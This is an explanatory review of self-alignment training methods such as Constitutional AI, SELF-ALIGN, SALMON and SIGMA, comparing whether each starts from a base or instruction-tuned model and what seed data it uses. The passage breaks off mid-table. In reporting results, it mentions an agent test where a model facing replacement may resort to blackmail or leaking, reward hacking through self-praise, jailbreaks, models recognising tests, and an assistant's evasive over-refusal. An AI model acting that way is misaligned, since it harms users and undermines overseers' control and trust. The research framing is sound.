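# Do self-alignment methods start from raw base models? The role of instruction-tuned checkpoints and seed data

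## Base models, tuned models and the jobs a model does in self-alignment

Self-alignment methods train a language model towards desired behaviour on data that the model itself generates, criticises or judges. A few written principles usually guide the process. These methods are attractive because they need less human labour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that conventional alignment takes tens of thousands of human judgments about which answers are better. In contrast, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe their method as "virtually annotation-free" in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*.

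When researchers report that a model aligned itself, readers need to know what kind of model they started with. Some groups start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Others start with a tuned assistant, which already reflects many human examples and judgments. These continue to influence the data that the assistant writes for its own training.

Base and tuned models respond very differently to the same prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one of each the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a text predictor from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant of the same size, produces only a statement that Bush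 was president in 2006 and the dates of his two terms. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens to Agents* that a model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as more text to complete. This matters for self-alignment because a request such as "criticise your last answer" is an instruction.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the tokens before it. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. The resulting network is called a base model.

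Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the data. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so the network learns to produce answers rather than requests. Human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 such demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, according to Barolo. Newer systems often use millions, many machine-written.

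Demonstrations show a model how to respond, but not which of two acceptable responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information in three steps. First, annotators compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, called the reward model or preference model, to give each answer a single score that predicts the annotators' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. If the annotators judged only helpfulness, the result is a helpful-only model, which Bai and colleagues note tends to obey harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

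Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both.

With AI feedback, a model supplies the comparisons or scores instead of a human annotator. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that model labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased, so any quirk of the judge recurs throughout the data. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models for reasoning, notes in a footnote on AI feedback that the judging models have already had preference training. Human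 labels can therefore influence a pipeline that collects none, which is the simplest case of inherited supervision. This is not inevitable, since Bai and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model as the judge.

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training it. An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt, which the model imitates for as long as the example stays there. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, got pretrained models to act as an assistant with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc. It somewhat reduced small models' ability on other tasks but made little difference to large ones.

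Context distillation makes the effect of such a prompt permanent. Askell and colleagues trained a new copy of the model to give text the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave it with the prompt. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Context distillation worked better than fine-tuning the model on the words of the prompt.

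In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) change which model writes the training text. They object that the older version trains the unprompted model, the student, on text written by the prompted model, the teacher, although in use the student must continue from its own words, including its mistakes. In their version, the student writes an answer without the prompt, and the teacher, which sees the prompt, computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On a set of medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 59.4% unaided and 66.4% with a specialised prompt. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0% after older context distillation and 76.3% after the new version. The technique is useful for self-alignment because the teacher and student can be the same network, so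 a model can be trained to follow a page of principles without the prompt and without using another model.

### Five jobs, and who does them

A self-alignment pipeline has up to five jobs for a model. A model may write the training prompts and the first answers to them. In some pipelines, a model then identifies the faults in an answer and rewrites it, which is called critique and revision. A model may also judge which of two answers is better, or score a single answer. The fifth job is to be the model whose weights the training changes.

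Researchers can use different checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, for the five jobs. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by the absence of continuing human involvement, and still allows teacher models, critics and reward models from outside. Under a definition this broad, the claim that a method "starts from a base model" can be true for only some of the jobs.

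Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method and the best-known pipeline of this kind, uses two checkpoints. In their method section, Bai and colleagues use a helpful-only model to write, criticise and revise answers, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions. Their abstract suggests a single checkpoint, because it describes sampling answers from an initial model and then fine-tuning "the original model" on the revised ones.

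*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work the other way round. The model being trained starts as the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B and, after a first round of fine-tuning on human-written examples, writes and scores its own answers. In the main experiments, however, the new prompts come from Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's tuned version of the same model. Sun and colleagues come closest to using a base model throughout, with Meta's LLaMA-65B. By contrast, *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for every job, Qwen 3.6-27B from the Chinese developer Qwen, which had already been through post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining).

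| Pipeline | Writes prompts | Writes first answers | Critiques and revises answers | Judges | Network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | People and a pretrained model | Helpful-only model; later, the model from the first training stage | Helpful-only model | Pretrained model; helpful-only model in one variant | Pretrained model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | The model in training | No such step | The model in training | Llama 2 70B base, after fine-tuning on human examples |
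| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-65B base | LLaMA-65B base; in the last stage, its self-aligned version | No such step | No such step | LLaMA-65B base |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 3.6-27B, post-trained | Same model | No such step; the model refines its tasks instead | Same model | Same model |

People who ask where a method starts usually mean the last column, which can be the least informative. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a network to reproduce the answers in its training set. If an instruction-tuned model wrote those answers, a base network trained on them indirectly learns an assistant's behaviour. If the tuned model wrote only the prompts, the network picks up much less of that model's behaviour, because the answers came from elsewhere.

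### What a seed can contain

The seed is whatever the procedure receives before the model trains on its own output. It can include example conversations or a tuned checkpoint, which is the richest kind of seed because it carries the effects of every demonstration and comparison used to train it. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and added 1,630 worked examples of how to score an answer, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

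Seed data can also include preference labels. Bai and colleagues used no human labels about harm, but they trained their preference model on a mix of 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and machine-generated comparisons.

Some seed data consists only of short texts: prompts from which the model generates more prompts, a constitution, and a few exemplars. Sun and colleagues used 195 prompts, a constitution of 16 principles, and 5 exemplars, which they report as fewer than 300 lines of human annotation in total. If the starting model were already tuned, this kind of count would leave out the labels used to tune it, however many there were.

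An earlier self-aligned model can also serve as a seed. Yuan and colleagues trained a series of models, each after the first starting from its predecessor's weights and learning from preference data that the predecessor generated. Sun and colleagues went back to the raw base weights in the last stage of their procedure, but trained them on long answers that their self-aligned model had written.

### What "base model" refers to

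In the strict sense, used in *Position*, a base model has had pretraining but no post-training. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for the model to which they apply their own method. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen 3.6-27B their base model but say their method assumes a post-trained model with reasoning abilities. The Qwen developers' model card, as reproduced by Mirai, a company that compresses models to run on Apple chips, describes the released weights as post-trained. Ye and colleagues label a row "Base Model" in their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although both models are instruction-tuned.

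This is harmless in a table of results, where the reader only needs to know which row came before training. It is misleading when someone cites the work as proof that alignment can begin from a base model.

Even a base model in the strict sense may have been trained on instruction data. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more selective body of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists instruction data among the ingredients, and cites studies in which making it about 1% of the training samples significantly reduced the instruction tuning needed afterwards. *Position* treats mid-training as part of pretraining, so a checkpoint trained this way still counts as a base model.

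Ordinary training text may have a similar effect, because some of it may have been written by other language models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the researchers could not rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and they regarded davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example. A recent base checkpoint may therefore have learned some of an assistant's habits without any formal tuning, so an experiment that succeeds from one is weaker evidence that predicting human text is enough.

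### Three views on where to begin

Bai and colleagues start with a model that already follows instructions and use its own critiques and judgments to make it harmless as well as helpful. Sun and colleagues argue that alignment can start with a base model, a page of principles and a few exemplars, without help from any model that others have already aligned. Yuan and colleagues take a middle course, fine-tuning a base model on a small set of human-written examples before letting it generate and score the answers it learns from.

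## The case for starting from a helpful assistant

A request for self-critique is an instruction, so a model has to be able to follow instructions before it can correct itself. Supporters of starting from a tuned model also see no reason to train a raw base model to be helpful when their aim is to add harmlessness. According to Bai and colleagues, the first stage of Constitutional AI can start from any model trained to follow instructions.

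*Self-Refine* (2023), which involves no training, offers some support for this requirement. Researchers prompted a model to write an answer, then repeatedly give feedback on it and rewrite it. This improved the answers of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, could write a first answer but did not reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation.

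However, Vicuna was not a raw model. Its developers had trained it on conversations, and the researchers suspected that this was why it handled new tasks in a prompt poorly. Tuning a model as a chatbot therefore does not guarantee that it can revise its own work. The researchers concluded that a model must be good enough at either following instructions or learning from examples in the prompt. Base models might therefore work too, since they can also imitate examples.

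Bai and colleagues had another reason to start from a helpful-only model. Their earlier assistant, trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user raised an objectionable topic, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. A helpful-only model has not learned to be evasive. Its harmful answers contain specific faults to critique, and the revision can then explain what is wrong with the request.

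Training for the two goals separately also makes the rules easier to change. A developer who wants different behaviour on harmful requests can edit the principles and rerun the pipeline from the same helpful model, without collecting new human labels about harm.

### Constitutional AI, job by job

The pipeline begins with red-team prompts, which are messages meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends an app. The researchers then add a prewritten request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers add another prewritten request to remove the harmful content, and the model writes a new answer advising against the hacking.

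The new answer had the same format as the old one, so the researchers could repeat the cycle. They ran it four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Even this model sometimes wrote a critique when the researchers wanted a revision, or the reverse, until they added worked examples of both to the prompt.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 in total. To preserve helpfulness, they added about 271,000 ordinary answers, two for each helpfulness prompt. The helpful-only model wrote all the revisions and ordinary answers.

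The fine-tuned model then starts the reinforcement learning stage. It writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A judge receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and a principle from a second set of 16. The researchers do not ask the judge for a written verdict. They take the probabilities p(A) and p(B) that it gives to the two options and rescale them to add up to one:

P(A is better) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

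If the judge gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the label for A is 0.75. A pretrained model can act as the judge because the prompt ends with "The answer is:" and the model only has to continue the text. The researchers also include several worked examples of the task in the prompt.

In one variant, the judge reasons step by step before choosing. The researchers switched to the helpful-only model for this variant, since it typically wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so they restricted the labels to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the final assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

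The judge's labels then join the human comparisons about helpfulness in the preference model's training data, and the rest follows ordinary RLHF.

| Data in Constitutional AI | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 182,831 | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496; a pretrained model wrote 140,335 |
| Revised answers | About 731,000 | Helpful-only model |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |
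| Ordinary helpful answers | About 271,000 | Helpful-only model |
| Comparisons about harm | 182,831 | Judge model |
| Comparisons about helpfulness | 135,296 | Crowdworkers |
| Human labels about harm | None | – |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 965,442 | Machine-generated |
| Principles | 16 for revision, 16 for judging | Researchers |

In Constitutional AI, one model criticises its own answers, and the researchers train a different model on the revisions. The common summary, in which a model learns from its own criticism, is wrong.

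Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. After the supervised stage, the new model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than an assistant trained on human labels for both goals. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than either and almost never evasive. Part of this lead may come from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers whose labels trained the other assistant had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasive answers, which later counted against that assistant in the tests.

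### Open recipes built on tuned models

The introduction to NVIDIA's guide to Constitutional AI also describes a single model, saying that the AI fine-tunes "the original model" on its revised answers. However, the guide's commands load two checkpoints. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, writes, criticises and revises the answers. The base version, Mistral-7B, is then trained on the revisions and a separate set of helpful examples. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, judges pairs of answers. Before training the reward model, the engineers mix in Anthropic's human comparisons about helpfulness, the same kind of human label that Bai and colleagues kept.

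Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) recommends starting from a chat model that follows instructions, "preferably with no alignment baked in". It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct because that model was helpful and had few guardrails. This recipe, too, needed worked examples in the prompt, because revisions could begin with unwanted phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". In Hugging Face's experience, small models especially need such examples.

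Their recipe has no separate judge. They treat each revised answer as better than the original and train on these pairs with DPO. If the model misses a fault and the revision is no improvement, the pair still enters the training data with the revision marked as preferred.

Hugging Face trained the base version of Mistral-7B on the revisions and on UltraChat, a public set of assistant conversations. In a test of ten prompts, too few for a firm estimate, the finished model avoided undesirable content on all ten, compared with five for a model trained without the constitutional data. When the developers added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat a model's safeguards, the scores fell to five and one.

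The helpfulness scores are more relevant to the choice of starting model. Adding a small share of constitutional data raised the score on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of ten, from about 6.25 to 6.38, even though that data was about avoiding harm. The developers think their model probably inherited some of Mistral-7B-Instruct's helpfulness. If they are right, the model learned general skills as well as the principles from the revisions.

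In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to personality instead of harm. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a deliberately malicious one. They then trained the instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Training has two stages, and the student learns to imitate its own text only in the second. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts given the constitution, and the student answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the student to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the second stage, the student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on them with supervised fine-tuning.

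An instruction-tuned student suits this design because it can already answer the prompt. The two answers can therefore differ in character, rather than in whether the model answers at all. Maiya and colleagues describe the result as a change in manner more than in content.

Training on the self-written data also made the persona easier to recognise in one test. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, a trained model wrote the second, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the second reply. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both. For Qwen, it rose from 0.66 to 0.86. The researchers report little effect on general ability except with the malicious persona, though Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with the two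 benevolent personas they tested.

### SIGMA: one tuned model in every job

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, rely more on the starting model than Bai and colleagues did. In SIGMA, the post-trained Qwen 3.6-27B also invents the situations it is trained on. The researchers supply a Model Spec (a constitution with explanations attached), a list of 12 subject areas such as medicine and national security, and instructions for each step. They also name three sources of trouble: a malicious user, malicious material in a document or tool output, and misaligned goals in the model itself.

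The model writes 935 short scenarios from these. It then acts as a task designer and turns each scenario into pairs of tasks that differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. It also writes a marking rubric for each task and sample answers that should pass or fail.

Separate calls to the same model check every pair. The sample answers must pass or fail as intended, and the rubric must agree with the Model Spec. The model must also fail at least one of the two tasks, because it would learn nothing from a pair it already handles well. If a check fails, the designer receives feedback and tries again. This process produced 7,137 pairs.

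Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of training on these tasks. In the supervised version, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt with the Model Spec in view. The researchers discard any answer that breaks the spec, keep the one with the best rubric score, and train the model to produce it without seeing the spec. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward for an answer is

R = R_rubric × R_spec

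where each term is the share of yes-or-no checks that the answer passes. An answer that meets four of five rubric items and six of the eight sections of the spec earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Multiplying the two scores means that an answer cannot make up for a complete failure on one by doing well on the other.

The researchers then tested the model in settings quite unlike its training data, which consisted of single prompts and replies. AgentHarm scores how far a model with tools carries out 176 harmful tasks and how well it completes 176 harmless counterparts. In Agentic Misalignment, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and could respond with blackmail, leaking or murder. The table gives the results with 95% confidence margins.

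| Model | AgentHarm: harmful tasks (lower is better) | AgentHarm: harmless tasks (higher is better) | Agentic Misalignment, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B before training | 22.6 ± 5.0 | 76.6 ± 4.2 | 79.1 ± 2.6 |
| Constitutional AI baseline | 26.0 ± 5.2 | 78.3 ± 4.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 ± 4.6 | 65.3 ± 5.8 | 27.2 ± 2.9 |
| Deliberative Alignment, supervised | 15.5 ± 4.4 | 71.8 ± 4.9 | 11.6 ± 1.9 |
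| SIGMA, supervised | 14.8 ± 4.2 | 76.7 ± 4.7 | 3.8 ± 1.2 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 14.9 ± 4.2 | 76.9 ± 4.6 | 9.0 ± 1.7 |

STAR-1 is a curated safety dataset that relies on outside models. Deliberative Alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason over a written specification. The fall on Agentic Misalignment is large, and SIGMA's lead there is well outside the margins of error. On AgentHarm, SIGMA's supervised version is about level with Deliberative Alignment on harmful tasks and does better on harmless ones. The supervised version did slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.0%.

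The Constitutional AI baseline tests only part of the original method, because Zhang and colleagues reproduced the supervised stage without the judge or the reinforcement learning. They also trained the tuned Qwen model on its own revisions, whereas Bai and colleagues trained a pretrained model. The baseline is therefore closer to the popular one-model summary of Constitutional AI than to the 2022 pipeline. It also used prompts that Qwen wrote directly, without the checking process, so the comparison measures the effect of SIGMA's tasks as well as its training method.

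Other results suggest that SIGMA relies heavily on what its starting model can already do. When the researchers switched off the supervised model's step-by-step reasoning during testing, its misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The Qwen model's rate without reasoning was 84.0% before SIGMA training, so the training still helped, but much of the improvement depended on reasoning. Removing the model's checks on its own tasks raised the rate in the reinforcement learning version from 9.0% to 20.3%.

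These findings are consistent with the view that self-alignment uses skills the model learned in earlier training. They do not show that a base model would fail, because every run started from the post-trained model. Zhang and colleagues also caution that models may recognise alignment tests, which could affect results like these.

### Reflect-Reasoning and its five starting models

Most of these methods train a model on one fixed set of principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to apply whatever principles a user supplies. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and writes a final version, all in one response.

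The researchers say their method needs no human-annotated training data, and they call the models they start from "base" models. But four of the five have "Instruct", "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) or both in their names: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The fifth is Qwen3.8-27B, which is also a post-trained model if its name follows the same convention as Qwen 3.6-27B.

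The first phase of training also uses a stronger tuned model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model in training writes a draft, and GPT-4.1 critiques it, decides whether to revise it, and writes any revision. After learning from these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning. A judge compares the model's draft with the original model's answer, which discourages the model from writing a poor draft that would be easy to improve. The judge also compares the revision with the draft to reward useful revisions.

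A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons on principles not used in training. Both the trained and original models had the principles in their prompts. When the original models were also explicitly prompted to criticise and revise, the judge preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. Human raters also preferred the trained models' answers, but by a smaller margin than the judge.

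Bell and colleagues also tried using the original Tulu model as the training judge. The model trained this way had a win rate of 89.2% against the original, compared with 78.2% after the first phase alone and 94.7% with the stronger judge. A tuned 8-billion-parameter model can therefore provide useful feedback for its own training. However, the model in training had already learned from GPT-4.1 how to write a critique, so this experiment was not self-alignment from start to finish.

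The researchers also compared their method with Constitutional AI, and their method won about 77% of comparisons on the new principles. As in the SIGMA experiments, their version of Constitutional AI started from a tuned model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. Testing on new principles favours their method, because it trains a model to handle them, while Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set.

### The objection about inherited labels

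Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) object in *SALMON* that this approach still depends on human preferences. They argue that earlier work on AI feedback mainly improved the safety of models that had already been through RLHF. Such methods still depend on the human labels from that "warm-up" stage, even if developers collect no more afterwards. Their alternative adds written principles about helpfulness and honesty to those about harm, so that AI feedback can also teach a model to be helpful and training need not start from an RLHF-trained model.

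The objection needs a small correction for Constitutional AI, because the network that Bai and colleagues trained had not already been through RLHF. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the SALMON paper, when they list ways of choosing a starting model. But the main point holds, because a model trained with RLHF wrote all the text in the supervised stage, and human judgments about helpfulness entered again through the preference model.

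Starting from a helpful assistant can be defended because Bai and colleagues claimed to remove only the human labels about harm. They write in their discussion that they still relied on human labels for helpfulness, and that their long-term goal is to make human supervision more efficient, not to eliminate it. In the abstract, they less carefully describe the list of principles as "the only human oversight", which is true of harm but not of the assistant as a whole.

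Constitutional AI is evidence that written principles can replace human labels about harm once a helpful model exists. The objection does not undermine this narrower claim, because the inherited labels are part of the design. It does count against citing the method as proof that alignment needs no human feedback. Bai and colleagues did not regard the helpful starting model as indispensable. They expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could become helpful and learn to follow instructions without human feedback, but they left that experiment to future work.

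## The case for starting from a raw base model

Bai and colleagues left open whether prompting alone could make a pretrained model helpful. The following year, Sun and colleagues tested something close to this with a method called SELF-ALIGN. It turned the base model LLaMA-65B into an assistant named Dromedary, using a few pages of text and no training answers from an existing assistant.

"Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision", which introduced SELF-ALIGN, argues that Constitutional AI needs an RLHF warm-up because it relies on self-critique. SELF-ALIGN has no critique step. The model sees all the rules before it answers and picks the ones that apply, whereas Constitutional AI uses a rule only to correct an existing answer. A base model can pick rules by imitation. If a document lists some rules and shows an assistant following them,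 the model predicts a continuation in which the assistant follows them again.

Sun and colleagues describe their method as alignment "from scratch". They contrast it with Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots whose developers fine-tuned LLaMA models on text from OpenAI's assistants and so relied indirectly on the human labels used to train those assistants. They wanted a method for developers who cannot or do not want to use such assistants.

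### SELF-ALIGN in four stages

In the first stage, the base model writes the training prompts. It starts from 175 tasks that people wrote for an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and produces more like them. To get harder questions, Sun and colleagues added 20 types of question that a model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or real-time information. The model proposes topics for each type, then writes questions about them. This stage produced 267,597 ordinary prompts and 99,121 harder ones.

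The second stage produces the answers. Each new prompt goes at the end of a fixed text of about 1,800 tokens, which contains the 16 principles and 5 exemplars. The base model continues the text with a line of "internal thoughts" about which principles apply, then an answer. After filtering out poor answers, the researchers had 258,878 prompt-answer pairs.

The third stage, called principle engraving, fine-tunes LLaMA-65B on the pairs after removing the principles, exemplars and internal thoughts, so the model learns to give such answers without the long prompt. The fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the base model with the full prompt.

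However, the engraved model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia instead of answering the question. The fourth stage, verbose cloning, addresses these problems. The researchers wrote a prompt describing an "extensive" version of the assistant, used it to get 358,777 longer answers from the engraved model, and trained the base model on those answers.

### One exemplar, and what the model made of it

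In one exemplar, a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2025. Sun and colleagues wrote both the assistant's internal thoughts and its answer by hand. In the thoughts, the assistant notes that the question is about 2025 and its knowledge ends in 2021, so rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. In the answer, it says that its knowledge stops in September 2021, when Joe Biden was president, and that it cannot predict who will be president in 2025. It advises the user to check the latest information.

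The researchers published some of the answers the model generated from this prompt. When asked for the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, it produced internal thoughts that classed the season as a future event and chose rule 12. Its answer repeated the exemplar almost word for word, from the September 2021 cut-off to the advice to check the latest information. The researchers picked this example as a good illustration, so it may not be typical, but it shows what an exemplar adds to a rule. Rule 12 is only a statement that the assistant's knowledge is dated and may be inaccurate, so the wording, layout and polite half-refusal came from the exemplar.

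No tuned model wrote the answers that Dromedary learned from, but the people who wrote the exemplars it copied knew how tuned assistants behave. The exemplar answers often begin "As an AI language model", and in the same paper Vicuna, which learned from conversations with ChatGPT, uses that phrase when asked about the weather. Sun and colleagues also drew on Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot for their principles.

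The finished model, Dromedary, did not always copy the behavior shown in the exemplars. Another exemplar shows the assistant declining to describe Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, and asking for more context. When the researchers put the same question to Dromedary, its answer described a nonexistent professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. A third exemplar covers a weather question, but when asked about the weather in New York, Dromedary gave the city's population and land area. Dromedary runs without the exemplars or the principles, and training on hundreds of thousands of answers did not make it handle even these two cases reliably.

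### Aligning first, then teaching helpfulness

Sun and colleagues say they reverse the usual order of training, which starts with instruction following. In their account, the second and third stages make the model harmless and reliable, and verbose cloning then makes it more helpful. They leave open which order is better.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. About three quarters of the pairs used for principle engraving came from ordinary tasks, such as writing, explaining and listing, and one exemplar shows the assistant writing a short program. So the model was learning to carry out requests and follow the principles at the same time. Verbose cloning mainly made its answers longer and fuller.

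Verbose cloning lowered some scores, an effect the researchers call a "verbose tax". On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers fell from 74% to 72%, although the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 57% to 61%. Scores on several multiple-choice tests also fell slightly.

Dromedary improved on its starting model, LLaMA-65B, which scored 53% for answers that were both truthful and informative. But Vicuna scored 84% with 13 billion parameters, a fifth as many. When GPT-4 judged answers to about 80 open-ended questions from Vicuna's developers, Dromedary beat Alpaca and OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. Starting from a base model was possible in 2023, but training on ChatGPT's answers gave better results on these tests.

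### What the count of 300 lines leaves out

The published count covers 216 seed prompts, principles and exemplars. For principle engraving, Sun and colleagues also used a modified set of 910 question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project, about four times as many items as the 216, to teach the model to identify itself correctly. These pairs have a narrow purpose and make up less than 0.4% of the training data, so they probably contributed little to Dromedary's general ability.

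Dromedary also had extra help in the comparison on Vicuna's questions, because the researchers placed two example conversations in its prompt. One was about a coding problem. The other came from Vicuna's own prompt and answered a question about renewable energy with a long, well-organised list. The prompt therefore gave Dromedary new demonstrations of the kind of answer the judge was likely to favour. The researchers also ran the comparison without these examples and found similar strengths and weaknesses across question types.

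These omissions make the count too low, but they do not refute the main claim. The base model wrote the prompts and the first answers, and a model trained only on those answers and the 910 pairs wrote the final training data. The seed was small, but each example contained a lot of information about how an assistant should sound.

### SALMON: preferences from a self-aligned judge

SELF-ALIGN has no preference training, which Sun and colleagues added later in 2023 with SALMON. Their model, Dromedary-2, starts from the base version of LLaMA-2-70B.

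The process begins with SELF-ALIGN, now with 6 exemplars and 17 principles. The resulting model then writes two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and judges them itself. For each of ten principles, such as being concise or ethical, the researchers measure its preference as

score = log p(A) − log p(B)

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities it gives to choosing each answer. They repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and average the results, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

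In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels but are not given to the reward model. SALMON's reward model scores each answer based on the prompt and a list of principles. To train it, the researchers pick a few principles at random for each pair of answers and reverse some of them, so that the model also learns to apply prohibitions. The label is based on the principle for which the two answers' scores differ most.

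The paper gives an example with three principles. Answer A scores 2 for being concise, 3 for being ethical and 6 for being specific, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. If the researchers reverse the ethical principle, B's two-point lead on it becomes a two-point lead for A. The other gaps are only one point, so the label favours A. The reward model then learns from the loss

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

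where r is the score it gives to an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead.

Reinforcement learning follows, using three principles drawn at random from a list of 14 for each prompt. Because the reward model takes written instructions as input, the researchers can change what it rewards by editing a sentence.

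### Rules written against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without giving better answers. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues noticed three forms of this. The model gave general advice instead of a solution, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary lessons, such as a second worked example after solving a maths problem.

Developers using ordinary RLHF deal with this by collecting new human comparisons as the model changes, which Meta did every week for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one extra principle against each habit. To test this, they added a sentence of self-praise to answers in an existing set of human comparisons. With ordinary principles about helpfulness, the reward model agreed with the human choice only 17.3% of the time. With principles such as one telling the assistant not to comment on its own answers, agreement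 rose to 89.8%.

This saves a lot of labour, but people still provided the feedback. The researchers had to read the model's answers, recognise what was going wrong and describe it. Their published total of 31 principles appears to omit these three, since it consists of the 17 from SELF-ALIGN and the 14 used in reinforcement learning.

Because the judge had not been through RLHF, it sometimes struggled to tell which answer was more helpful. The researchers therefore also added two bonuses to the reward by hand, separate from the principles. One was for replying in the user's language. The other was for longer answers to general questions, to build in what users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer.

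### How far "0 preference annotations" holds

Dromedary-2 compares well with LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta built from the same base model using far more human data. The last two rows use the counts that Sun and colleagues published.

| | Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
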